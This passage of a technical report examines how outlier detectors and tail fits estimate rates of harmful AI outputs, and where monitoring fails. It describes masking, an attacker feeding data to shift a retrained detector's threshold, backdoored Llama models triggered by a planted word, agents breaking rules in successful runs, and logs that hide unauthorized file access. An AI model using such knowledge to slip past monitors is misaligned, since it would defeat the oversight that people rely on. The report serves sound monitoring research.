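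An analyst can correct for missing observations if they know how the observations were lost. *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (2017) estimates the tail index, which is 1/ξ for a heavy tail, from data whose largest values are missing. The method can also distinguish a heavy tail whose largest values are missing from a light tail. It could suit a logging system that crashes on the largest incidents and records everything else. A detector that gradually loses cases at every level has no clear cutoff above which the data are missing.

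### Detection that rises with severity

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If the analyst records how many database rows each session deletes, a session that deletes 40,000 rows may be easier to detect than one that deletes three. The probability of detection cannot exceed 1, so any such increase must eventually level off as the number of deleted rows grows.

If the true tail is again (x/u)^(−3), but s(x) is x/(10u) up to 10u and 1 beyond it, the detector now catches a tenth of the cases at the threshold and all those past 10u. Overall, it catches about 15% of the exceedances. Between u and 10u, the density of the caught cases falls as x^(−3), the rate for a tail of (x/u)^(−2), instead of x^(−4). Since 99% of the caught cases lie in this range, a fit gives ξ close to 1/2.

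The table compares the resulting forecasts, assuming that 0.1% of outputs exceed u.

| Selection probability | Estimated ξ | Forecast above 2u in a billion outputs | Above 10u | Above 100u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exceedances caught (the truth) | 1/3 | 125,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Constant, 3/4 | 1/3 | 93,750 | 750 | 0.75 |
| Falling, u/x | 1/4 | 46,875 | 75 | 0.0075 |
| Rising, x/(10u) up to 1 | about 1/2 | about 37,000 | about 1,500 | about 15 |

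When the detection rate rises with severity, the forecast is too low at 2u because the detector misses most of the milder cases. The forecast matches the true value near 7u and is about fifteen times too high at 100u, so missed cases can make an estimate too high as well as too low.

With enough data, an analyst could detect this bias by raising the threshold to 10u, where the detector catches everything and the fit recovers the right tail. But only one exceedance in a thousand is above 10u. A log with 1,000 exceedances would have about five caught cases above 5u and about one above 10u, far too few for a fit.

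### When severity is only correlated with unusualness

In practice nobody knows s(x), but an analyst might hope that unusual outputs tend to be severe. Suppose the outlier score and the severity score both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.6, which would be high for a detector trained without labels. In a log of a million outputs, about 19% of the 10,000 in the top 1% by outlier score would also be in the top 1% by severity, compared with 1% if the two scores were unrelated.

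The overlap between the most unusual and the most severe outputs shrinks further into the tail, to about 9.5% for the top 0.1% and about 5% for the top 0.01%. Of the 100 most unusual outputs in the log, about five are among the 100 most severe.

Tail dependence measures where this decline ends. It is the limit

χ = lim P(severity in its top share q | outlier score in its top share q), as q → 0

If χ is zero, the two scores are asymptotically independent, which means that their very largest values almost never occur together. Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, established the condition for this. He used it to show that χ = 0 for any two normal variables with a correlation below 1, as de Carvalho and Ramos (2012) recount in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*. Rescaling the severity score to give it a heavy tail would not change the result because, as *Asymptotic independence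 for unimodal densities* (2009) notes, the separate distributions of the two variables do not affect asymptotic independence.

Other kinds of dependence have a positive limit. For the bivariate t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, Manner and Segers (2009), in *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas*, give the formula

χ = 2 t_{ν+1}(−√(ν + 1) · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where t_{ν+1} is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.6 and ν = 4, χ is about 0.31. So the same correlation is compatible with an overlap that vanishes and with one that never falls below 31%.

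Measuring the overlap at a moderate level does not show which case applies. Manner and Segers simulated pairs of normal variables whose correlation drifted over time, and fitted a t model with a fixed correlation to each of 1,000 samples. Where the correlation drifted most, the fits estimated the overlap at the 1% level with an average error of 0.03, but they implied a χ of about 0.30 when the true value was zero. An analyst with labels for the top 1% of a log could similarly overestimate the overlap in the top 0.01%.

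The shrinking overlap matters most when reviewers read only the outputs the detector ranks highest. Suppose they have time to read 100 outputs out of a million and want the 100 worst. If the detector's scores correlate fairly well with harm, its top 100 will include about five of them.

If the flagged share stays fixed, however, the detector in the same normal model catches a larger share of cases as severity rises. With 1% of outputs flagged, it catches about 12% of cases at the 99th percentile of severity and about 45% at the 99.99th. The flagged cases above the 99th percentile exceed it by 0.45 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.34 for all cases above it. A tail fitted to the flagged cases is therefore too long, even though χ is zero. Flagging 10% of outputs would raise these rates to 56% and 88%, which would reduce the distortion but give reviewers ten times as much to read.

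A zero χ therefore does not imply that a fitted tail will be too light. The direction of the bias depends on how s(x) changes above the severity threshold, and a correlation measured over the whole log does not determine that.

### A fixed flagged share

With contamination set to 1%, the detector flags 10,000 outputs in a log of a million, however many are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, can therefore be at most 0.5% if 50 outputs are harmful and at most 50% if 5,000 are. If 20,000 are harmful, the detector must miss at least half of them.

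An analyst can also mistakenly use the contamination setting in the tail formula as ζ, the share of outputs above the threshold u. If the setting is 1% and reviewers find that only 500 of the 10,000 flagged outputs exceed u, the right share for the flagged data is 0.05%. Using 1% instead makes every tail probability twenty times larger. Counting the flagged outputs above u fixes this error but does not recover the cases that the detector missed.

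Ideally, the setting would match the true share of anomalies. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, observed that there were no good methods for estimating that share and proposed one that combines the scores of several detectors. It returns a probability distribution for the share instead of a single number. On 22 data sets the distribution was well calibrated, and using its mean to set the threshold improved detection over several alternatives. This makes the setting less arbitrary, but the method still estimates the share of unusual observations, which could rise without any change in harm if, for example, many users suddenly began writing in a rare language.

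Flagging a fixed share of outputs also makes the chance of catching a given harmful output depend on the rest of the log. Suppose that in March the detector flags 10,000 outputs, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. In April a new feature adds 10,000 harmless outputs that look more unusual than any of these. They fill the whole quota, so the detector catches no harmful outputs and the forecast falls to zero, even though the system is no safer.

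### The filter design in road safety

Road-safety researchers have already combined outlier detectors with tail fits to estimate the rate of crashes from near misses. Their natural measure of severity is the time to collision, the seconds left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course. Their results show how much the selection step can matter when severity is measurable.

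In *Application of a Machine Learning–Based Sampling Method in Extreme Value Theory*, Khan, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) estimated rear-end crash risk from video of a freeway in Memphis. They selected extreme events with an ordinary threshold, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, then fitted a tail model for two severity measures to each selection. With the best pair of measures, all three methods gave estimates within the 99% confidence interval of the observed crashes. The support vector machine improved accuracy by 21% over the other two. This is encouraging for outlier detectors, though it comes from one road segment. It also shows that changing only the selection method can change the estimate noticeably.

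Wei and Zheng (2025), in *Investigating the Hybrid Approach of Anomaly Detection and EVT*, found that the performance of anomaly detection depends on the shape of the data. On a large highway data set where events become rarer as they become more severe, an isolation forest and a robust version of the Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as an ordinary threshold. Both did worse on an intersection data set with a double-peaked distribution, but improved after the researchers reshaped the data. On smaller data sets, raising the contamination setting, which flags more observations, improved the results, sometimes beyond those of the ordinary threshold. This fits the normal example above, where flagging more outputs made detection less dependent on severity. The isolation forest's results also changed with the order of the data.

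An outlier detector can flag unusually safe encounters as well as dangerous ones. *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) handles this by fitting only the dangerous side of the scale. It applies an isolation forest combined with the robust Mahalanobis detector to 2,844 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at a crossing in Athens. After detection, the removal of repeated events and other processing, 2,348 encounters remained. A threshold of about one second to collision then cut these to 54 for the tail fit. Because the severity threshold removed most of the encounters, the detector had less opportunity to distort the tail than if it had flagged 1% of a log.

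The estimated crash risk was 0.021 under the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), and 0.006 and 0.069 under two other tail models. Converted to crashes per year, the GPD estimate was 0.572, almost exactly the observed 0.571. But the conversion appears to use the crash record, which would make the match weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. One version of the GPD estimate has the same 95% interval as the observed crash rate, to three decimal places.

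AI developers cannot simply copy this approach from road safety, where the camera measures the time to collision for every encounter. A detector saves AI developers work only when scoring the severity of every output would be laborious.

### Masking and swamping

s(x) depends on how common each kind of harm is, as well as on the detector. Outliers can distort a detector's model of ordinary data so much that it misses them, an effect called masking. The same distortion can make good observations look like outliers, which *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) calls swamping.

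Consider a detector that uses a single feature and flags outputs more than three standard deviations from the mean. Ordinary outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on this feature, and every harmful output has the value 10. The harmful outputs raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so their distance from the mean shrinks as they become more common:

| Harmful share of the log | Standard deviations from the mean | Flagged? |
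|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.9 | yes |
| 1% | 7.0 | yes |
| 10% | 2.9 | no |
| 20% | 2.0 | no |

If a share ε of the outputs is harmful in this way, their distance can never reach √((1 − ε)/ε). At 10% that ceiling is 3, so the detector cannot flag them even if their value is 10 million. A developer who counted flagged cases would therefore find no harm of this kind once its share reached 10%.

In this example, a detector with a fixed contamination setting would still rank these outputs as the most anomalous. But if they make up 10% of the log and the setting is 1%, it could flag at most a tenth of them. Nearest-neighbour detectors can also get the ranking wrong, because repeated cases are close to one another and so don't look like outliers.

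Such clusters are realistic. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) notes that anomalies often form small groups in practice, and links these groups to masking. In AI monitoring data, a jailbreak that spreads on a forum could produce thousands of similar harmful answers within days.

Attackers can also create masking deliberately. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, describes an attacker who knows that a detector keeps updating its threshold. The attacker feeds the detector fake data that stay within the accepted range but differ enough to shift the threshold, until the real attack no longer stands out. A detector retrained weekly on recent logs would be open to the same tactic.

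Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend fitting the detector to the majority of the data and then measuring how far each observation departs from that fit. In the example with 20% harmful outputs, the analyst could replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a scaled median distance from the median, and the harmful outputs would then score about 7 instead of 2.0. This remedy relies on most of the data being good. That is probably a safe assumption for serious harm across a whole log, but it may fail within a small slice, such as the sessions of one customer who uses the system mainly for fraud.

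A contamination setting that is too low or too high can cause similar errors. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, consider tests in which the analyst must specify the number of outliers in advance. If the number is too low, the remaining outliers stay in the comparison group and make the suspected ones look less extreme, which is called masking. If it is too high, a few large outliers can cause the test to label ordinary observations as outliers too. In their simulations, masking was worse when the outliers were tightly clustered. They also warn that setting the threshold too low in a heavy-tailed sample makes the estimated tail too heavy, which hides outliers that lie beyond it.

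Masking changes the shape of the fitted tail as well as the rate. If rudeness is common and leaked credentials are rare, masking removes mild cases and makes the tail look too heavy. If a single severe attack becomes popular, masking removes severe cases and makes the tail look too light.

Swamping does less damage if reviewers score every flagged output accurately. The harmless outputs then fall below the severity threshold and stay out of the fit, so they mainly waste reading time. But scoring errors can turn them into false exceedances. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are severe, and a judge model wrongly gives high scores to 1% of the rest. The fit then contains about 100 false exceedances alongside the 50 real ones. In the score-tail design, the GPD is fitted to the outlier scores themselves, so there is no severity score to filter out harmless oddities, and all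 of those above the threshold enter the fit.

### Errors and possible corrections

Most of these errors come from outputs the detector did not flag. A random audit of unflagged outputs can measure some of what is missing, but the flagged data alone usually cannot.

| Assumption | Error if it is false | Can the flagged data alone correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches every exceedance | If it misses the same fraction at every severity, all estimates are too low by one factor and ξ is right | No |
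| Detection does not fall with severity | ξ is too low, and the estimate falls further short at higher levels | No, unless the analyst knows the form of the loss |
| Detection does not rise with severity | The tail looks too heavy; estimates can be too low near the threshold and too high far out | Only if enough cases remain above the level where detection becomes constant |
| The most unusual outputs are also the most severe | A short review list misses most of the worst cases; the tail may look too light or too heavy | No |
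| The flagged share equals the share of harmful outputs | Too high or too low, depending on the setting | In part: reviewers can remove harmless cases but cannot add missed ones |
| Harmful cases are rare and scattered | Masking makes the rate too low; ξ can be wrong in either direction | No; a robust refit needs the full log, though not labels |
| Flagged outputs are harmful | Swamping makes the rate too high and can change ξ | Yes, if reviewers score severity accurately |

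## Experiments with labelled data on whether detectors find harmful cases

Researchers can measure a detector's recall and precision on data where they know which cases are bad. They run the detector without the labels, then compare its flags with them. How well the results carry over to monitoring depends on where the bad cases came from. Texts on a different topic, or outputs from a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger word, are unusual and may be easier to detect than harmful outputs in real logs, which can look ordinary.

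### Tests on numerical data

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detection methods on 57 datasets. The data include medical diagnoses and financial fraud, and anomalies make up less than 40% of each dataset. Fourteen methods were unsupervised, including the local outlier factor (LOF), nearest-neighbour distance and the one-class support vector machine. Nine were supervised and learned from labelled examples. The other seven were semi-supervised and combined a few labelled anomalies with unlabelled data.

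The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of ordinary observations that the detector flags) as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary observation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Han and colleagues found no unsupervised method that was significantly better than the rest across the datasets. With labels for 1% of the anomalies in the training data, the semi-supervised methods reached a median AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the supervised methods. Most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised method with that 1%, while most supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do so.

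A developer may have labels for less than even 1% of its harmful outputs. If there are only 50, for example, that would mean having no labelled examples. The labelled anomalies in these tests also came from the same datasets as the anomalies the methods had to find, whereas in deployment the next harmful output may be of a kind that nobody has labelled.

Han and colleagues also simulated four types of anomaly. LOF was best at finding local anomalies, which differ from their immediate neighbours, and nearest-neighbour distance was best at finding global ones, which lie far from most of the data. For these two types, and for anomalies that break the usual relationships between features, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that used labels. Choosing that method requires knowing the type of anomaly in advance.

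The methods with labels did better on clustered anomalies, however, because these resemble one another and a few labelled examples can represent the whole cluster. If a popular jailbreak produces a thousand similar harmful answers, a developer who has found several of them should probably train a classifier to find the rest.

When each anomaly appeared six times in the data, the median AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by 16%, while the medians for the other two groups of methods changed by less than 0.2%. This drop is the masking effect described in the previous section.

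Researchers still use these datasets, though sometimes under easier conditions. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) follows the ADBench protocol but trains every model on data without anomalies, whereas a developer's log still contains its harmful outputs.

### Why a good AUROC can hide poor precision

AUROC does not depend on how common the anomalies are, but precision does. If π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

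precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, and a detector has 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million outputs, it catches 60 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 6% of the outputs it flags are harmful. In a benchmark where 10% of cases are harmful, 98.5% of the cases the same detector flags would be harmful.

This detector would have an AUROC of about 0.99 if the scores of harmful and harmless outputs were normally distributed with equal spread. Under the same assumption, the table shows what lower AUROCs would mean for a log of a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, when the threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1%.

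| AUROC | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 22 | 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |

A detector with 6% precision can still help reviewers. They would find 60 harmful outputs by reading about 1,060 flagged ones, whereas the same number chosen at random would probably contain none. The 40 missed cases matter more for a tail estimate.

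Some studies also report AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so a value of 0.3 is poor if 25% of the cases are positive and excellent if 0.01% are.

### Anomalies in text

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests 19 detection methods on eight collections of text. In each collection, one category served as the anomaly, such as food articles among other news or spam among ordinary messages, and most of its texts were removed to make it rare. Most of the methods ran a standard detector on encodings of 768 or 3,072 numbers per text. The methods trained on ordinary texts only, and anomalies made up roughly 10% to 17% of each test set.

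In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) had language models rate how anomalous each text was in five of these datasets, without training them for the task. One version of the prompt named only the ordinary categories, and the other also named the anomalous one.

The table compares GPT-4o's AUROC with that of three detectors that used the 3,072-number encodings. One of them, LUNAR, is a neural network that scores each observation from its distances to its neighbours.

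| Dataset (anomaly) | Isolation forest | LOF | LUNAR | GPT-4o, anomaly not named | GPT-4o, anomaly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (world news) | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BBC News (entertainment) | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| N24News (food) | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Movie reviews (negative) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Text messages (spam) | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

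The isolation forest, a popular default for numerical data, did little better than guessing on most of these texts. On the spam dataset it did worse than guessing, usually ranking ordinary messages as more unusual than spam. DATE, a method that works on the words themselves, scored 0.94 on that dataset. Li and colleagues attribute its success to the strings of digits, odd formatting and urgent phrases in spam. Harmful answers from a fluent language model would rarely have these features.

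The encoder mattered as much as the detector. LUNAR's AUROC on Yelp reviews rose from 0.65 with the smaller encoding to 0.95 with the larger one. On movie reviews, all eight detectors scored below 0.5 with the smaller encoding, so they tended to rank positive reviews as more unusual than negative ones.

Most of these anomalies are texts on another subject. One of the "world news" anomalies that Li and colleagues print is a report that US stocks should open slightly higher, although business news counts as ordinary in the same dataset. Negative reviews are a better test for monitoring, since they share their subject and style with the positive ones. With the same encoder, LUNAR reached 0.95 on Yelp but only 0.65 on movie reviews, so a developer who had tested it only on restaurant reviews would have greatly overestimated its performance on movie reviews.

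The benchmark *Text-ADBench* (2025) reports that past results can predict how well a detector will do on a new text dataset. This could help developers choose a detector, but they would probably need past results on harmful outputs to predict recall on them.

Precision was also modest where AUROCs were high, even though at least 10% of the test texts were anomalies. On short messages labelled by emotion, with fear as the anomaly, LUNAR had an AUROC of 0.93 but an AUPRC of 0.31.

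Telling GPT-4o what kind of anomaly to look for made the largest difference. When Yang and colleagues told it to look for food articles, its AUPRC rose from 0.33 to 0.90. It could then look for a known category instead of deciding what was unusual, much as a judge model looks for outputs that meet a definition of harm. Without this information, GPT-4o did worse than LUNAR on two of the five datasets. GPT-4o may also have seen these public datasets in training, which would inflate its results.

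### Planted triggers

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) tested detectors on harmful outputs from versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B that had a backdoor, meaning that a trigger word in the prompt made the model answer harmfully. The detectors used attention patterns, which record how strongly each word influences the processing of the others, and activations, the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next.

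The detectors were the Mahalanobis distance, two kinds of autoencoder, and principal component analysis (PCA), which measures how far an observation lies from the main directions in which the data vary. All were trained only on harmless examples. An ensemble flagged a case if at least one detector did.

Chaudhary and Barez report 96% accuracy in detecting harmful cases. They calculate it on the harmful cases alone, so other studies would call it recall. In the basic backdoor test, the ensemble had a recall of 97% to 100% but an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.87.

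The lowest AUROC implies many false alarms. If a detector reaches full recall at a false-positive rate of F, its ROC curve stays at 1 from that point on, so the area under it is at least 1 − F. With full recall and an AUROC of 0.66, F must be at least 34%, if both figures describe the same score. In a log of a million outputs with 100 harmful ones, the ensemble would catch all 100 and flag at least about 340,000 harmless outputs. This problem is easy to overlook because the test data had balanced numbers of harmful and harmless cases.

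The detectors varied widely in how many harmful cases they caught. On Llama-3's attention patterns, one autoencoder caught all of them, the Mahalanobis distance 81%, PCA 19% and the other autoencoder 3%. Without labels, a developer who used only one of these detectors would not know whether it was catching all the harmful cases or almost none.

The harmful cases were also unusual because they were deliberately tied to a trigger word. For Llama-2, the distinctive attention pattern appeared at that word, so the detectors may have been recognising the trigger rather than the harm. When Chaudhary and Barez altered the model's internal state at the trigger, its output changed strongly, which confirms that the trigger causes the harmful answers in these models. But an ordinary model that gives a wrong drug dose has no trigger to detect. Known harmful cases also helped shape the method, because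 the researchers chose which layer's activations to monitor after analysing where the backdoor was most visible.

### Agent traces

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on records of AI agents' runs from four benchmarks, covering 17 agent designs and 39 underlying models. PrefixGuard is a supervised method that learns from completed runs, each marked as a success or a failure. After every step of a new run, it estimates the risk that the run will soon fail.

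Huang and colleagues tested three methods for finding anomalies in software logs. One applies PCA to counts of the agent's actions. The other two, DeepLog and LogBERT, are neural networks that give high scores to unlikely sequences of log entries. They also tested a neural network (an LSTM) designed to predict how business processes will end.

PrefixGuard had the highest AUPRC in all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon. On average, it beat the LSTM, the next best method, by 12 to 22 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and it beat the three log-anomaly methods by more.

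Supervision may not explain the whole difference, because PrefixGuard read full records of each step, including the tool's arguments and results, while the LSTM received only the tool's name and status. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to the outcome labels and the fuller records together.

The recall figures are less one-sided. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, PrefixGuard caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, while DeepLog and LogBERT caught 8% to 56%. PCA caught at least 81% on three of the four benchmarks, but its alerts came just before the run ended, which makes it almost useless for stopping an agent in time. If its actual false-alarm rate stayed near 10%, PCA may still suit tail estimation better than its AUPRC suggests, because an analyst who studies finished logs does not need early alerts.

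The positives here are failed tasks, but most failures are harmless, and an agent can complete its task while doing something it shouldn't. Huang and colleagues wrote down five rules for agents in a retail benchmark, checked runs against them, and found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs. A monitor trained only on success and failure would learn to treat these 21 runs as good.

An agent may also cause harm that leaves no evidence in the log. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs do not necessarily contain enough evidence. They also compare whether logging tools record permissions. If a tool doesn't, an agent that reads a file without authorization leaves the same trace as one that was allowed to read it.

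### Real conversations

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested outlier detectors on natural traffic, but to find dissatisfied users rather than harm. They used 824 user messages from 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. A message counted as positive if it came right after such an answer, and 17.8% of the messages were positive. They scored encodings of the messages with LOF, LUNAR and two kinds of autoencoder.

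The detectors performed poorly on these positives, which were neither planted nor taken from another topic. Given only the user's message, they reached an AUPRC of 19% to 23%, compared with 17.8% for guessing. Given ChatGPT's preceding answer instead, they reached 20% to 26%.

LOF improved to 33% when it received the user's previous message along with the current one. This matched the best result from a small language model trained on labelled messages and beat GPT-5.1, which reached at most 26% without training. Saito and colleagues think the useful signal is a change in the user's behaviour. In one example, a user who had asked for an Instagram bio replied to ChatGPT's draft with only "SHORTER", a message that would be hard to classify on its own.

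The 33% is encouraging for unsupervised detection, but it was the best of 32 combinations of detector, encoder and input. Each test set had only about 44 positive messages, so some of the improvement could be luck. The trained model also had fewer than 100 positive examples to learn from, and it might have outperformed the unsupervised detector with more.

User dissatisfaction is a poor measure of harm. Someone who asked for instructions to make a poison and received them would probably be satisfied, and a patient who received a wrong drug dose might be too, at least at first.

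### Unforeseen harms and known harms

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that anomaly detection can identify misuse, unexpected new abilities and failure modes that nobody has seen before, but they do not test this. They also suggest that better detectors can reduce alarm fatigue, in which operators begin to ignore warnings. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about 94 of every 100 alarms would be false even with the detector that has an AUROC of 0.99, and this could easily cause alarm fatigue.

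The case for supervised classifiers is that developers already know many of the harms they worry about and can write examples before any appear in the log. A classifier trained on poison recipes can detect one even if it isn't unusual. The results on text support this, since GPT-4o did better on four of the five datasets when the prompt named the anomaly.

Classifiers can also miss more harmful cases when the task differs from their training. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that use a classifier to watch for harmful content as it appears. On one dataset, the classifier had been trained to judge incomplete text. The other dataset consisted of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and there the monitors used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier without that training. False alarms stayed within the set limit on both datasets, but the monitors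 detected a much smaller share of harmful cases with Llama Guard. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap.

A fair test of the argument about unforeseen harms would train a classifier without examples of one kind of harm, then compare its recall on that kind with an outlier detector's. ADBench doesn't do this, because its labelled anomalies come from the same datasets as the anomalies to be found. The version of AD-LLM that withholds the anomaly's name comes closer, and in that version neither LUNAR nor GPT-4o was consistently better. So an outlier detector is still worth using to look for the first example of a new harm, but once reviewers have labelled a few, a classifier will usually be better at finding the rest.

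These experiments are also of limited use for estimating tail risk because their yes-or-no labels can't show whether recall rises or falls with severity. Adding severity scores would help only if the benchmarks also had a much larger number of severe cases. If a benchmark contains 60 harmful outputs and a detector catches all of the six most severe, its true recall at that level could still be as low as 61%, because a detector with 61% recall would catch all six about 5% of the time.

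## Tail distributions fitted to scored model outputs

When an analyst scores every output for severity, the tail fit does not depend on a detector to select observations. The fit can still go wrong in several ways, which Zhou found when fitting generalized Pareto distributions (GPDs) to toxicity scores.

Zhou gave four open models 30,000 sentence openings each from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of openings that can lead a model to produce toxic language, and collected one completion per opening. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). Detoxify, the toxicity classifier from the first section, scored every completion. Zhou asked whether the shape parameter ξ can separate models that look the same on two simpler measures, the mean score and the tail value at risk (TVaR), which here is the average score of the worst tenth of completions.

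### Five checks

Zhou fixed the rules before the full-size runs. A difference in shape between two models counted only if the pair passed five checks:

1. The mean scores are practically equal. The whole 95% confidence interval for their difference must lie inside a narrow band, because merely failing to find a difference could reflect a small sample.
2. The TVaRs are practically equal, by the same kind of test.
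3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The GPD fits the exceedances of both models. The Anderson–Darling test, which compares the observed values with the fitted curve, must give a p-value above 5%.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down.

The two estimates of ξ also had to be more than 0.10 apart, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. No pair met all these conditions, though three results looked like findings before failing one of the checks. The checks on means and TVaRs matter only for comparing models, so an auditor who fits a tail to the log of a single system needs only the other three.

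### How many exceedances the shape needs

In a pilot, Qwen completed 2,000 openings normally and again with random noise added to the numbers that represent its input. Each condition had 100 scores above the 95th percentile. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97 with the noise, and both fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 openings, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

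With n exceedances, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, as long as ξ is above −1/2. The pilot's difference was therefore only about 1.1 standard errors. To detect a true difference Δξ between two models, each needs at least

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

exceedances. Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false finding, z₂ is 0.84 for a 20% chance of missing a real difference, and ξ is the approximate shape of both tails. The table gives the result for ξ near 0.

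| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Completions needed, threshold at 95th percentile | Completions needed, threshold at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

These are minimum figures, because Zhou's rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with known shapes and 1,500 exceedances per model, pairs of models whose shapes differed by 0.15 passed 90% of the time. Pairs that differed by exactly 0.10 passed about 46% of the time, because the estimated difference falls short of 0.10 in about half of samples. Pairs with equal shapes passed at most 4% of the time.

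Detecting a difference in ξ takes more data when the tails are heavy. With ξ near 0.9, as in the pilot, detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 5,700 exceedances per model, and the full-size run had about 1,500. That run found a difference of 0.009, with a margin of error of about 0.14. This shows that the pilot's effect was mostly noise, but it doesn't exclude a real difference of 0.10.

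An auditor with 1,570 exceedances from one system still has a wide range of forecasts. If the estimate of ξ is 0.2, its 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.26. In the example from the first section, where 1% of outputs exceed u and the scale is 1, that interval gives a forecast of between about 80 and 2,300 outputs above u + 30 in the next billion.

### Scores with a ceiling

In the full-size runs, the estimates of ξ above the 95th percentile of the Detoxify scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would indicate extremely heavy tails for all four models. However, the Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for three of them. The highest estimate, for Mistral-Nemo, would imply an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. That estimate fell to −1.01 when the threshold was raised to the 99th percentile.

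Zhou attributes the problem to the ceiling on scores. Of Mistral-Nemo's completions above the 99th percentile, 14% scored above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95, which put many scores just below the ceiling. As the threshold approaches the ceiling, this clustering pushes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape parameter towards −1, where the GPD becomes a uniform distribution between the threshold and the ceiling.

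The remedy was to convert each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On this scale, with the threshold at the 99th percentile, all four models passed the Anderson–Darling test, and the estimates of ξ were between about 0 and −0.18.

The ceiling explains the estimate of −1 better than it explains the estimates near +1. For small scores, the logit nearly equals log s. If the logits above a threshold decline exponentially with scale σ, the scores decline as s^(−1/σ), which gives ξ = σ. A ξ near 1 would then mean only that logits above the threshold exceed it by about 1 on average. Many of the scores above the threshold were probably small. In the pilot, Qwen's worst tenth averaged 0.02, so its 95th percentile must have been below about 0.04.

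The shape parameter ξ depends on the scale of the score as well as on the model's behaviour. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (2010) considers power and logarithmic transformations, which can change both the limiting shape and how quickly the tail approaches it. It proposes estimating the transformation along with the other parameters, so that the results reflect uncertainty about the scale. An estimate of the probability of exceeding a threshold is easier to interpret than ξ because a score above 0.99 and a logit above about 4.6 are the same event.

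The logit doesn't make the classifier's scores a better measure of harm, because it leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. The report of passengers shouting at a driver, from the first section, still ranks above the fictional murder threat. An analyst who extrapolates to a logit of 10 is forecasting how often the classifier's scores will be extremely close to 1, which may have little to do with how often the model will cause serious harm. The transformation also fails for a judge that can give a score of exactly 1, which has no finite logit.

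### Results that depend on the threshold

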